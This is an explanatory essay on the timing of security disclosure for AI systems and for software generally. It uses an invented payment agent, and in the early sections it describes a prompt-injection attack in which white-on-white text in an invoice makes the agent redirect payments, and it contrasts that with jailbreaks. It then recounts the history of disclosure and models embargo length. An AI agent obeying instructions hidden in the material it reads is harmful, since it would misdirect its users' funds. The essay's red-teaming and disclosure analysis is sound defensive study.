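# When to publish failures of AI systems: security research before and after deployment

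## What is the timing problem in publishing failures?

Security researchers look for ways to make computer systems break their own rules, and many publish what they find. They have mostly published after a system came into use, and the timing problem is whether they should look for failures and publish them before then. Publication can warn users, push a developer to fix the system and teach other engineers to avoid the same mistake, but it can also teach attackers. The balance between these effects depends a good deal on timing, because a failure endangers nobody while the system exists only on paper but may endanger every user once the system is in use.

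### One system, five stages

This example uses an invented product called Tally to introduce the terms. Tally is an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as email, a browser or a command line so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. It reads a small firm's incoming email, matches suppliers' invoices to orders and pays the invoices from the firm's bank account.

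At the design stage, Tally is a document and some diagrams. Its engineers have decided that the model that reads the invoices will also have authority to pay them. They have written a threat model, a statement of who might attack the system, with what access, and what needs protection. It covers thieves who steal an employee's password but does not mention suppliers. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of security failures since 1988, has found such gaps to be common. In the web edition of *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), it describes makers of internet-connected devices who drastically underestimate how hostile their products' environment will be, and it expects makers of AI systems to do the same.

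Tally is still only a design, so nobody has seen it fail. It may already contain a vulnerability, which is a weakness that lets someone make a system break its own security rules. CERT/CC notes that vulnerabilities can arise as early as the design phase. At this stage, the company could fix the weakness by redrawing a diagram. Publishing it now would put no Tally customer at risk, though it might embarrass the company or expose a rival's product that shares the design and is already on sale.

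Six months later, a prototype runs on made-up invoices and a dummy bank account. The company pays two people to red-team it, which means attacking the system with permission to find its failures. One of them sends an invoice with white text on a white background that says to send this payment and all later ones to a new account, and Tally does so. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone places text in material an AI system reads, and the system wrongly follows it as an instruction. The underlying weakness extends beyond Tally. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, and agents are more vulnerable because they read emails and web pages as part of their normal work.

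The doctored invoice is an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The company now knows exactly how one failure happens, but only in a version of the agent that no customer will see. Publishing it now would not endanger Tally's future customers, but the white-text trick might work on other firms' agents. The company would need a few weeks to build a rule that a person must approve every new bank account, and the rule would weaken part of the sales pitch.

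The other red-teamer types a long story into Tally's chat window and gets the model to write a forged letter from a bank. This is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. People often call jailbreaks "prompt injection", as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained. The survey *SoK* (2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal and target (getting past the model's own safety training) and an injection by its method (overriding instructions that the system ought to trust). Some attacks fit both definitions.

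The attacker usually differs too. In a jailbreak it is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, whereas hidden instructions in a web page or document come from someone else, and the user may be the victim. That paper also recognises "direct" injection, in which a user types something that overrides the developer's instructions. A defence against jailbreaks is not enough to stop prompt injection. For direct injection, *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) explains that the attacker may ask for a task that the safety rules permit and only the higher-ranking instructions forbid. The white-text invoice is similar, because asking Tally to pay a bill is harmless and only the payee is wrong.

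Twenty firms then take part in a limited trial. Deployment begins here, when people outside the developer's tests start to depend on a system. The trial uses real email, and Tally pays one bill twice because the supplier sent it in German and again in English. No attacker caused this, so it is a flaw rather than a vulnerability. A flaw is any behaviour of an AI system outside what its makers intended, whether or not an attacker is involved. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed the word because the security profession's definition of a vulnerability leaves out problems such as bias. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses it as the broadest category, including problems that have not yet hurt anyone.

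If somebody publishes the white-text exploit during the trial, twenty firms are at risk, but the company can phone them and switch Tally off. The repair may cost more than it would have before the trial. Cattell and colleagues point out that if the fault is in the model rather than the software around it, the developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose.

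Wide release means deployment to the general public or to most of the intended users, rather than a trial or preview. Forty thousand firms now use Tally, and knowledge of its failures grows fast because so many people use it, a few of them hostile. Publication could hurt any of those firms. The company's remedy is a patch, a change issued to remove a vulnerability from a system already in use. If Tally runs on the company's own servers, a patch can reach most customers quickly. If customers run their own copies, each must install the patch. CERT/CC therefore distinguishes a product from its instances, because the company may have repaired the product while thousands of unpatched copies remain open to attack. For devices with built-in software, the remedy may be replacement.

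After some years of use, Tally has an installed base, meaning the users, products and standards that already depend on its design and make it hard to change. Accounting packages connect to it, suppliers format their invoices for it, and many firms have let go the clerks who used to check payees. Everyone in the trade now knows about hidden text. But separating the reading of invoices from the authority to pay them, which once required only redrawing a diagram, would now disrupt all these arrangements, so the company patches one phrasing after another and leaves the design alone. CERT/CC calls skimping on component security a false economy because it postpones a much larger cost until after deployment, though this is a judgement by practitioners and CERT/CC gives no figures to support it.

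### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described this pattern in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) summarizes his argument that, to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that these effects exist or will exist, and must be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but lack this knowledge. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered it, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Seventy years later, the harms were plain and the car was everywhere. He called the cause of this rigidity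 entrenchment, meaning that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one requires changing many.

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed even though prediction was hopeless. He advised choosing options that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be found quickly and are easy to undo. Tally's engineers would have followed this advice if they had built the payment authority as a separate part that they could withdraw without breaking the rest. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that nobody can say how much of it to buy without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge held to be unknowable at the start. When time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course may be reasonable. Croy argues instead that the consequences of most technologies can be predicted to varying degrees, so people don't have to choose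 between ignorance and hindsight. For example, the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

Security research can supply some of that intermediate knowledge. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) offers two ways out of the dilemma: keeping regulation flexible and predicting a technology's possible futures as early as possible. An attack on a prototype also comes early, but it produces an observation rather than a prediction. The red-teamer with the white text took an afternoon to find a failure that the company would otherwise have discovered through a customer's loss.

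Such attacks reveal more when the mechanism of harm is familiar, if the experience of environmental regulation is a guide. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that a new technology need not bring new kinds of risk, and that most regulatory successes of the past forty years concerned pollutants and energy flows that scientists already understood, whatever machine produced them. Prompt injection is now a familiar risk that anyone designing an agent to read strangers' text can expect. The article counts as harder cases the risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation and those that come from diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. Tally carries such risks too. Its customers dismissed their clerks, which a red team working with a dummy bank account would not have found.

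Early knowledge of a failure also meets only one of Collingridge's two conditions. Genus and Stirling recount his view that competition narrows the options a firm will consider and that experts attached to a technology tend to shield it from criticism. A firm can therefore ignore a red team's report and launch the system anyway.

### Too early and too late

Suppose the red-teamer had posted her colleague's exploit online the day it first worked. The company might already have planned the approval rule, or been about to drop the product. Her readers would then have learned about something that would never ship in that form, and they might take her next warning less seriously. CERT/CC accepts that one good reason to do nothing about a vulnerability is that a new version will soon replace the affected one. Early publication can also do harm even when a prototype has no users, because the same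 technique may work against agents that do.

By the time a late finding is published, many customers already depend on the system. They cannot easily leave, the developer can do little except patch around the design, and attackers who had not thought of the trick learn it while many copies are still unpatched. The delay has also harmed the firms that adopted Tally in the meantime without knowing about the flaw. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the dilemma is worse in AI than elsewhere because developers keep deploying systems in high-stakes settings, where serious harm may come before anyone recognises the problem.

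The right time to publish depends largely on whether a finding concerns one version of the system or its design. A certain sentence in Portuguese gets past Tally's filter, but this may no longer be true of next month's model. Tally also takes in text from strangers while it has the authority to pay, and this will be true of every version until somebody changes the design. Publishing the design problem early therefore wastes little effort, whereas a report on the Portuguese sentence may soon be out of date. At the prototype stage, however, even the engineers may not know which of their decisions will last.

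### Three separate choices

Arguments about "early disclosure" tend to treat three decisions as one: when to look for failures, when to tell the developer, and when to tell the public. Different people are responsible for these decisions.

While Tally is a design or a prototype, outsiders have no access, so the company decides who may examine it. After release, anyone with an account can examine it, but researchers who fear a lawsuit may choose not to. To address this fear, the law or a company's terms can include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies recommend such a promise in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) because a supplier's internal testing may not find everything.

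Whoever finds a failure decides when to tell the developer. They usually have little reason to wait, because the developer is in most cases best able to fix the fault at its source.

People disagree about when to tell the public about a vulnerability. Under full disclosure, a researcher publishes the vulnerability and its technical details at once, without waiting for a patch. Under coordinated disclosure, which much of the software industry eventually adopted, the researcher tells the developer privately first and publishes after a patch or an agreed deadline. The period between the private report and publication is the embargo. It carries a risk of rediscovery, in which someone else, possibly an attacker, independently finds the same vulnerability. For this reason, CISA warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, and adds that leaks become more likely as more people share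 the secret. People also disagree about what to disclose. CERT/CC reduces the whole process to two recurring questions, what to do with the knowledge and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" For example, a researcher could announce that Tally obeys hidden text but withhold the invoice that proves it.

The three decisions can be combined in almost any way. A company can attack its own prototype in March, repair it in April and never publish. A researcher can find a failure in Tally's fifth year, write to the company the same day and go public three months later. So an argument for looking earlier is not by itself an argument for publishing earlier, because Tally's engineers could have redrawn their diagram after a private report. The case for publishing before wide release also requires that people other than the developer, such as a competitor about to draw the same diagram or a firm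 deciding whether to buy, can use the knowledge while it is still easy to act on.

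## Why do security researchers publish the failures they find?

Locksmiths argued over whether to tell the public about failures in locks long before software existed. Those who favoured publication defended it much as computer security researchers did in the 1990s, and both debates concerned products that people had trusted for years.

### The lock controversy of 1851

Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, came to London in 1851 to promote his employer's lock at the Great Exhibition, and he did this by picking locks made by other firms. He told a group of scientific men that every British lock was easy to pick, and to prove it he opened one made by the firm Chubb in a few minutes. Some people who hadn't been there doubted this, so he invited Chubb to watch him pick another of its locks, on the door of a vault in Westminster, but nobody from the firm came. Eleven witnesses certified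 that he opened it in 25 minutes and locked it again in seven.

Hobbs and Dodd explained the method in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853). The bolt can slide back only when the key has lifted each of a row of levers, called tumblers, to its own height. Hobbs used a weighted tool to keep a steady pressure on the bolt. One tumbler would bind under the pressure, and he raised it until it moved freely. Then another would bind, and he repeated the process until none did. Because he dealt with the tumblers one at a time, each extra tumbler only added to his work, even though it multiplied the number of possible keys. Admirers of such locks liked to cite that number, which ran into the millions.

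Bramah's lock was harder to open. The firm displayed the padlock in its Piccadilly shop window with a sign offering 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. *National Insecurity* (Kastner, 2006) dates the challenge to 1801, while the firm said the lock was nearly forty years old. Either way, the firm had used the lock to advertise its security for decades before Hobbs opened it. He worked on it alone in an upstairs room for 51 hours, spread over sixteen days.

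The arbitrators awarded Hobbs the money. Bramah protested that nobody had watched him work, and that he had screwed part of his apparatus to the surrounding wood, which a burglar could hardly do to an iron door without being discovered. But when the firm took its padlock apart, it found defects it had not known about in its most famous product: iron sliders where there should have been steel, a keyhole three times too large, and a barrel about half the proper length. In 1851 it wrote that its newer locks were already better, and in 1853 that it had corrected all the defects since the Exhibition. Chubb added notches to its tumblers to defeat Hobbs's method.

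By then, people had begun to ask whether anyone should discuss such things in public. Hobbs and Dodd replied that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than a book could teach them. Honest owners needed to know which locks would fail, they argued, just as buyers of milk had gained from learning how dairymen watered it. They added that discussion would prompt inventors to make better locks. Hobbs had a stake in this argument, since he had supplied much of the book's material and corrected its proofs. The book also quotes a writer in *Frazer's Magazine* who thought it fortunate that few people had known the method before Hobbs taught it to every lock-picker in England, though neither side could count the thieves who already knew it.

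The claim about invention has better support. Hobbs and Dodd recount that someone once advertised a service picking Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys. Demand for the locks fell, and within days or weeks an employee of the firm devised false notches to mislead a picker. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* later described both the attack and this remedy, which its contributor thought perfect. The firm had changed its locks when a stranger was openly picking them, but the encyclopaedia's description prompted no further change for nearly twenty years.

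Hobbs's employer, Robert Newell, had learned the same lesson more privately. In America in the 1840s he picked a rival's "unpickable" lock, then his own, and used what he learned to design the lock that Hobbs brought to London. A maker who is willing to look for flaws in his own work can change the next design without first being humiliated in the newspapers.

### From private reports to Bugtraq

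At first, the computer security field preferred to keep the failures it found private. On 2 November 1988, a program written by a Cornell graduate student, later known as the Morris worm, began copying itself across the networks that preceded today's internet. By the next day it had clogged them so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Two scientists at DARPA, the US military's research agency, coordinated the response and recommended a permanent team, which opened as CERT/CC on 14 November. DARPA (1988) announced it as a focal point for handling emergencies and for finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

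William Scherlis, one of the two scientists, later told *Communications of the ACM* for its article *Computer Security* that they had wanted a place where institutions could safely share what they would not want to make public. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, because a university that fears embarrassment will report a break-in only to someone who will keep it private.

People sent vulnerabilities to CERT/CC, which checked them, told the developer and published them only once a fix was ready. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (2001), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier pointed out that a developer could therefore keep a vulnerability secret indefinitely by not fixing it. He wrote that many remained unfixed for years and that some developers threatened researchers who wanted to speak publicly. Schneier was partisan and gave no count, but others complained too. Alan Cox, a leading developer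 of the Linux operating system, told *The Register* (2001) that "just waiting for vendors sadly doesn't work".

Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list on 5 November 1993 as a deliberate alternative to CERT/CC, as Goerzen and Coleman recount in *From subversives to CEOs* (2022). Anyone could post a vulnerability, and at first no moderator reviewed the posts. The first archived message was about a recent CERT/CC advisory, and a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked its author for giving the facts "without a bunch of legal noise". Chasin introduced moderation in June 1995 because of the volume of chatter. Moderation later also kept out stolen credit card numbers and exploits with hidden malicious code.

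In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999), Rauch, a founder of the company that ran the Bugtraq mailing list, argued that reporting a vulnerability privately assumes attackers haven't already found it, when they may have had an exploit for months. Details also tend to leak while the developer is preparing a patch. An administrator who knows about a vulnerability can at least switch off the affected program. Rauch also argued that open discussion had taught programmers how to prevent buffer overruns, which let an attacker write data past the space set aside for it. New exploits of this type had fallen from ten a week to very few.

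Researchers also published failures to put pressure on companies, most of all Microsoft. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator access extract scrambled passwords from Windows NT. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw and told customers to protect their administrators' accounts. That summer three prominent hackers met Microsoft employees over dinner in Las Vegas. One of the hackers left encouraged, but another, Peiter Zatko, complained that they were "so not getting it". A few weeks later Zatko's group, the L0pht, sent mailing lists a new version of its password-cracking program.

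### The case against full disclosure

Marcus Ranum, who built security products, argued against full disclosure at the hacker conference Black Hat in July 2000, and then in *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), his column in the magazine *;login:*. He was concerned about ordinary users, who had not asked to take part in anyone's effort to improve software. He argued that full disclosure armed "script kiddies", attackers with little skill who download a finished tool and run it against one machine after another until they break into one.

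Ranum denied that publication taught programmers much. The Morris worm had exploited a buffer overrun in 1988, and twelve years later a huge number of attacks still did the same. That is hard to reconcile with Rauch's idea that the lessons trickle down to programmers, and the Code Red worm, which exploited another buffer overrun the following summer, supported Ranum's view. He thought the pressure that publication put on developers was equally overrated, because careful firms would issue patches without it and careless ones would ignore it. The L0pht's program was still cracking Windows passwords three years after the campaign began.

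Patches helped only people who installed them. Ranum cited a survey by the researcher Dan Farmer in which more than 60% of internet sites were running web servers with documented security holes. An exploit spread within hours, and even a diligent administrator could not read Bugtraq all day. No one needed a working exploit to check a machine, because a harmless program could detect outdated software. Ranum wanted developers held accountable for knowingly selling products that put customers at risk. But he asked researchers to work with them privately, or at least to give users two or three weeks' warning before releasing an exploit.

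A year later Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued against publishing exploits in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Worms had by then caused, by his estimate, billions of dollars of damage. All five worms he named had exploited vulnerabilities for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some had reused the published code and file names. Few people had installed the patches, some of which had been available for as much as a year, so the published exploits had evidently not frightened users into acting. He wrote that an administrator needs the patch, but no more needs the exploit than a person with a headache needs to know how to cause one.

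Microsoft had an obvious interest in fewer embarrassing announcements, but the reuse of published code was a problem for those who defended publication. If the worm's author copied the researcher's work, defenders could not justify publishing it by saying that criminals already knew everything.

### The replies

In *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001), Bugtraq's moderator, Elias Levy, had already disputed the most prominent case, the claim that the security firm eEye had made the Code Red worm possible by publishing too much about a vulnerability in Microsoft's web server. He wrote that Code Red descended from an earlier worm, whose author had exploited a different vulnerability in the same server without any public details. Code Red also used a more sophisticated attack than the one eEye had described. Levy conceded that eEye's announcement had probably prompted someone to release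 the worm, but thought Microsoft's own advisory could have done the same.

Levy's reply covers only one of the five worms Culp cited. Even for that worm, Russ Cooper, who ran a separate mailing list for Windows vulnerabilities, argued in the trade-press analysis *Full disclosure* that the published details had made Code Red's successor more virulent. Levy argued more convincingly against the proposed alternative, a closed circle of companies that would share the details among themselves. He named several exploits that had leaked from smaller groups, and pointed out that any criminal with a business name and a post office box could join one advance-warning scheme for $2,500 a year.

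Schneier's reply to Culp was more general. He asked readers to picture a graph of the danger from a single vulnerability over time. The danger is slight while nobody knows about the vulnerability, rises as word spreads, jumps when someone writes an easy-to-use tool for exploiting it, and falls after a patch, though never to zero. The aim is to minimize the area under the curve. Secrecy reduces the danger for a while, but the danger lasts longer if secrecy also removes the developer's reason to hurry. Whether secrecy helps overall therefore depends on how quickly developers fix flaws without public pressure, and Schneier thought their record showed that they were slow. He also defended publishing code that demonstrates an attack, since developers tended to dismiss anything less as theoretical.

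But he conceded that handing out easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible and possibly criminal, that developers deserved some weeks' notice, and that nobody should publish a vulnerability in a system such as air traffic control if it could not be fixed easily and exploiting it would do serious harm. Culp wanted researchers to tell the developer, wait for the patch, and then publish the affected products and the possible damage, but not the method of attack. Both men accepted private notice followed by publication, but they still disagreed about how much detail to publish and what to do about a developer who never produced a patch.

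### Coordinated disclosure and the lawyers

Coordinated disclosure settled the second disagreement by setting a deadline, after which the researcher may publish. Without that right, it would be the same as CERT/CC's original procedure. By 2001, CERT/CC had also adopted a 45-day limit.

Many researchers notified developers before publishing, even before this became a policy. Bugtraq encouraged its contributors to do so, according to Rauch. In a message to the list in November 2000, Levy argued that the danger of staying silent eventually outweighs the benefit of waiting. He also thought it pointless to give a developer a few days when everyone knew a repair would take longer, because this delayed the warning to users without producing a patch. Security professionals at a Stanford conference in November 2003 agreed that developers should hear first and have some time to act, according to a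 news report in the University of Fribourg's archive on *vulnerability disclosure policy*. An industry group published guidelines for such cooperation the next year, and Microsoft eventually adopted the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for its policy.

Telling the developer about a flaw before publishing it is risky for the researcher, because it also gives the developer time to prepare legal action. In the United States, much of the fear came from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts the publication of ways around copy protection. Schneier reported that the researcher Niels Ferguson had found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld it for fear of prosecution. Intel called the attack theoretical, and buyers could not tell who was right.

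In July 2005, a dispute between the network company Cisco and Michael Lynn showed that a patch did not remove the legal risk of publishing. Lynn, who worked for the security firm Internet Security Systems (ISS), had found that attackers could remotely take over Cisco's routers, which direct most of the internet's traffic. ISS at first agreed to let him present the work at the Black Hat conference, and a patch had been out for three months, according to LinuxSecurity's *Should Michael Lynn have kept his mouth shut?* In early July the two companies decided against the talk. They then learned that a draft was already in the conference book, and 20 pages on the vulnerability were removed from the printed copies, as eWeek reported in *Cisco Tries to Quash Vulnerability Talk at Black Hat*.

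Lynn resigned from ISS that Wednesday and gave the talk anyway. The companies sued him and the conference for copyright infringement, misuse of trade secrets and breach of contract. A judge barred Lynn and the conference from spreading the material further, and SC Magazine's *Cisco researcher quits to expose critical IOS flaws* reports that the judge also ordered Lynn to return Cisco's code. A non-disclosure agreement at an AI company can also support a claim for breach of contract.

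In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction* (2005), Cisco insisted that it had not sued over the discovery of a flaw, and accused Lynn and Black Hat of irresponsibly disclosing illegally obtained proprietary information. Lynn said that he had acted for national security and to stop the companies burying the research. Since a patch existed, the dispute was less about when to publish than about how much detail to publish, the other question on which Schneier and Culp had differed. Cisco could still object to publication months after the patch, because some customers might not yet have installed it.

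The injunction did little to keep Lynn's slides secret. Tech Monitor (2005) reported that copies were circulating online within a day, including passages he had chosen to leave out of his talk. But the injunction did work as a punishment, since the conference's organisers spent more than three months dealing with lawyers before the companies dropped the suit. Another researcher could conclude that following the procedure offered little protection without a safe harbour.

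### What publishing earns

Public benefit explains why publishing failures became defensible, but not fully why so many people spent their evenings on it. Goerzen and Coleman's history, which the veteran security engineer Adam Shostack praised on his *Shostack + Friends Blog*, explains much of the rest. Their full report, *Wearing Many Hats*, draws on dozens of interviews and on archives of the 1990s underground.

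Many hackers of the early 1990s had learned their skills by breaking into things, so they could not put them on a job application. Bugtraq let them show those skills legally to readers with NASA and university addresses. A precise post showed that its author understood a system better than the people who had built it. It also presented the author as someone who warned users, which separated "white hats" from criminals. As paid work appeared, some hackers dropped their pseudonyms. One told Goerzen and Coleman that he had wanted to take credit for his achievements under his own name.

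Some of the hackers later got security jobs. The L0pht became part of the security company @stake, and in 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority. Microsoft later hired former critics, a policy that one L0pht member summed up as "If you can't beat them, hire them". Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers' campaign much of the credit for Microsoft's change in priorities. But the worms of 2001 had also badly hurt Microsoft's customers, so embarrassment may not have been the only reason for the change.

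Critics noticed these rewards early. Ranum begged researchers not to make other people suffer for their egos, and Heiser (2001), in *Full Disclosure?*, complained that security professionals had found they could attract huge attention by "throwing rocks at Windows". Schneier agreed that people with a product to sell often published for publicity, but replied that a selfish motive does not make the information bad. Either side could cite Hobbs, who opened his own lock company in London after the Exhibition.

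Researchers give a more generous account of their own motives. In a survey for Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2026* (2026), 85% said that reporting a critical vulnerability mattered more than making money from it. Respondents may have overstated this because it reflects well on them, and Bugcrowd, which runs schemes that pay hackers for their findings, has reason to present hackers well. The survey also found that 65% had kept a vulnerability to themselves because they saw no clear way to report it, an answer that may be more informative because it is less flattering.

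If fame and employment are a large part of the reward, they probably influence what researchers attack. Newspapers will report a vulnerability in Windows because many of their readers use it, whereas an unfinished design has no users to warn. Researchers would then tend to prefer famous products already in use, even where earlier work could prevent more harm. This is an inference, but Heiser's jibe and the singling out of Microsoft are consistent with it. So is a message that Levy sent to Bugtraq in November 1999, after a reader objected to posts about obscure free programs. Levy defended the posts because the programs had many installations, sometimes more than their commercial rivals, and "people are vulnerable". By that standard, the list would have had less reason to discuss a design that nobody had installed.

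The same pattern could arise because outsiders lack access to prototypes. Some hackers gained that access by taking jobs with developers, where they could attack products before release. Schneier noted in 2001 that a few companies had begun trying to fix vulnerabilities at that stage. But the employer would own the findings, and competitors would usually not hear about them.

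## How long should a flaw in a system already in use stay secret?

Coordinated disclosure requires someone to decide how many days a flaw stays secret. CERT/CC chose 45, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, chose 90. In November 2026 the team decided to cut its limit to 60 days and then to 30, as Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure*. A short embargo pushes the developer to work faster but may end before a patch is ready, while a long one gives others more time to find the same flaw.

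*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this trade-off mathematically. Nobody can measure the model's inputs well enough to calculate how many days an embargo should last, but it is still useful for working out which changes would justify a shorter or longer one.

### The embargo model

A planner, such as CERT/CC, receives a report of a vulnerability on day 0 and tells the developer that it will publish on day T. The developer then chooses the day τ on which to release a patch, and tries to make this sum as small as possible:

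C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

C(τ) is the cost of producing the patch. It falls as τ increases, because a rushed repair takes programmers away from other work. L(τ, T) is the customers' expected loss from attacks, and λ is the share of that loss that the developer bears, for example through compensation or lost sales. The planner wants to minimise C + L, which includes all of the customers' loss.

The size of L depends on when attackers learn about the vulnerability. They may find it themselves on some day s, which nobody knows in advance. F(s) is the probability that they have found it by day s, and f(s) is the corresponding probability density. D(x) is the damage they do if x days pass between their learning of the vulnerability and the release of the patch. If the developer patches before publication, so that τ ≤ T, then

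L(τ, T) = ∫ D(τ − s) f(s) ds, with s running from 0 to τ.

If the developer misses the deadline, so that τ > T, then

L(τ, T) = ∫ D(τ − s) f(s) ds + (1 − F(T)) × D(τ − T), with s running from 0 to T.

The added term covers attackers who had found nothing by day T and learned about the vulnerability from the planner.

Arora, Telang and Xu found that without a deadline, a developer who bears only part of the loss patches later than would be best for everyone. An earlier deadline brings the patch forward, but neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy is the best policy. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) notes that these results still hold when some customers fail to install patches. He objects that the economists did not properly weigh the costs of early publication against the risk of rediscovery.

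Ozment also describes a rival model by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, in which no single deadline suits every case. The planner should set the deadline according to how hard the vulnerability is to patch, how dangerous it is and what kind of people use the product. When a vulnerability affects several developers, no deadline can guarantee that all of them will release a patch.

### A worked example

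To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose customers lose 1 unit of money for each day on which attackers know about a vulnerability and no patch exists. A patch on day τ costs the developer 400/τ, or 40 units on day 10 and 4 units on day 100. The developer bears a quarter of the customers' loss, so λ = 0.25. Attackers rediscover the vulnerability at a constant daily rate h, so F(τ) = 1 − e^(−hτ).

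The example also assumes that losses stop as soon as the patch is out. That is roughly right for software on the developer's own servers, but wrong for software that customers must update themselves. The example simplifies the loss to 1 unit every day, whereas the original paper uses a convex loss, meaning that each day does more damage than the day before.

Let h be 0.002, which gives attackers about an even chance of finding the vulnerability within a year. Waiting one more day after day τ saves the developer about 400/τ² in patching costs. Customers lose 1 unit that day if attackers already know about the vulnerability, so the expected loss is F(τ), and the developer bears a quarter of it. The saving equals the developer's share of the expected loss near day 96, so a developer left alone will patch then. If the developer bore the whole loss, it would patch near day 60, which is the best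 day for society.

A 60-day deadline achieves this. After publication, attackers certainly know about the vulnerability, so each day of delay costs the developer 0.25 units and saves only 0.11. The developer therefore patches on day 60, and the total cost to developer and customers falls from 12.8 units to 10.1. Full disclosure on day 0 would cost 50 units, because the patch would arrive on day 40 and attackers would know about the vulnerability until then.

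No deadline can make the developer patch before day 40. On that day, waiting one more day saves the developer 400/40², or 0.25 units, in repair costs, which equals its share of a day's losses. Patching any sooner would cost the developer more than it saved, even if the vulnerability were already public.

This floor becomes a problem when rediscovery is more likely. With h = 0.02, the best day for society is near day 30. If the planner sets a 30-day deadline, the patch still arrives on day 40, so the vulnerability is public for ten days before anyone can remove it. The total cost is 27.4 units, slightly worse than the 26.5 units with no deadline. The best deadline is 40 days, with a total cost of 22.5 units. A limit of 60 or 90 days would change nothing, because the developer already patches near day 50 in response to the higher risk.

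| Daily chance of rediscovery | Cost of patching on day τ | Patch day with no deadline | Best patch day for society | Shortest deadline the developer will meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 400/τ | 96 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.02 | 400/τ | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.02 | 100/τ | 30 | 18 | 20 |

Cheaper patching lowers the floor. If the cost falls to 100/τ, the developer will meet any deadline of 20 days or more. Making the developer bear more of the loss also lowers the floor, to 28 days with λ = 0.5 and the original cost. The convex loss in the original paper would make the floor less abrupt. Early publication would then make the later days of delay more expensive, so even a developer who was going to miss the deadline would patch somewhat sooner.

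### What publication did to developers and attackers

The model assumes that developers respond to publication. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using 420 vulnerabilities from the early 2000s. Many affected several companies' products, so the data included 1,429 pairs of a vulnerability and a developer. After disclosure, a developer who had not yet patched was nearly 2.5 times as likely to do so at any given moment as before. They estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by 35 days.

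The raw data, which are public, show the opposite pattern. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted how long vulnerabilities went without a patch, and those that became public lasted longer than those that only the developer knew about. The blog suggests that this is because researchers tend to report the most dangerous vulnerabilities privately and developers fix those first. A fair comparison must therefore adjust for severity and much else. The blog fitted a regression to do this, but called its quality very poor. The 35-day estimate may well be right, but it depends on the statistical adjustment.

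In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate traffic that are connected to the internet to attract attacks. They recorded traffic during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003, and checked it for attacks on 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities. They found attacks on only 44.

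In the simplest comparison, vulnerabilities published without a patch drew 0.74 more attacks per machine per day than those that stayed secret. A patch for a vulnerability that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 per machine per day. A patch that itself revealed a secret vulnerability increased them by 0.25, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Other analyses of the data give less clear results. When Arora and colleagues compared the average number of attacks on each vulnerability before and after patching, without allowing for time, patched vulnerabilities attracted the most attacks. Once they allowed for time, patches for known vulnerabilities again reduced attacks. Honeypots also cannot detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and a secret vulnerability is probably most valuable in those attacks.

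Attackers sometimes knew about vulnerabilities that were still secret. In 37 of the 214 observations of such vulnerabilities, somebody was already attacking them, on average about 250 days before publication. When a patch accompanied publication, the first attack came after an average of 16 days, compared with 40 days without one. Arora and colleagues inferred that attackers were learning from the patches.

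The vulnerability management company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute later studied 473 vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited. About a third had public exploit code before a patch existed. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that this gave attackers an average head start of 47 days. Companies using the affected software also took longer to install patches for these vulnerabilities, which contradicts the idea that a public exploit frightens them into acting.

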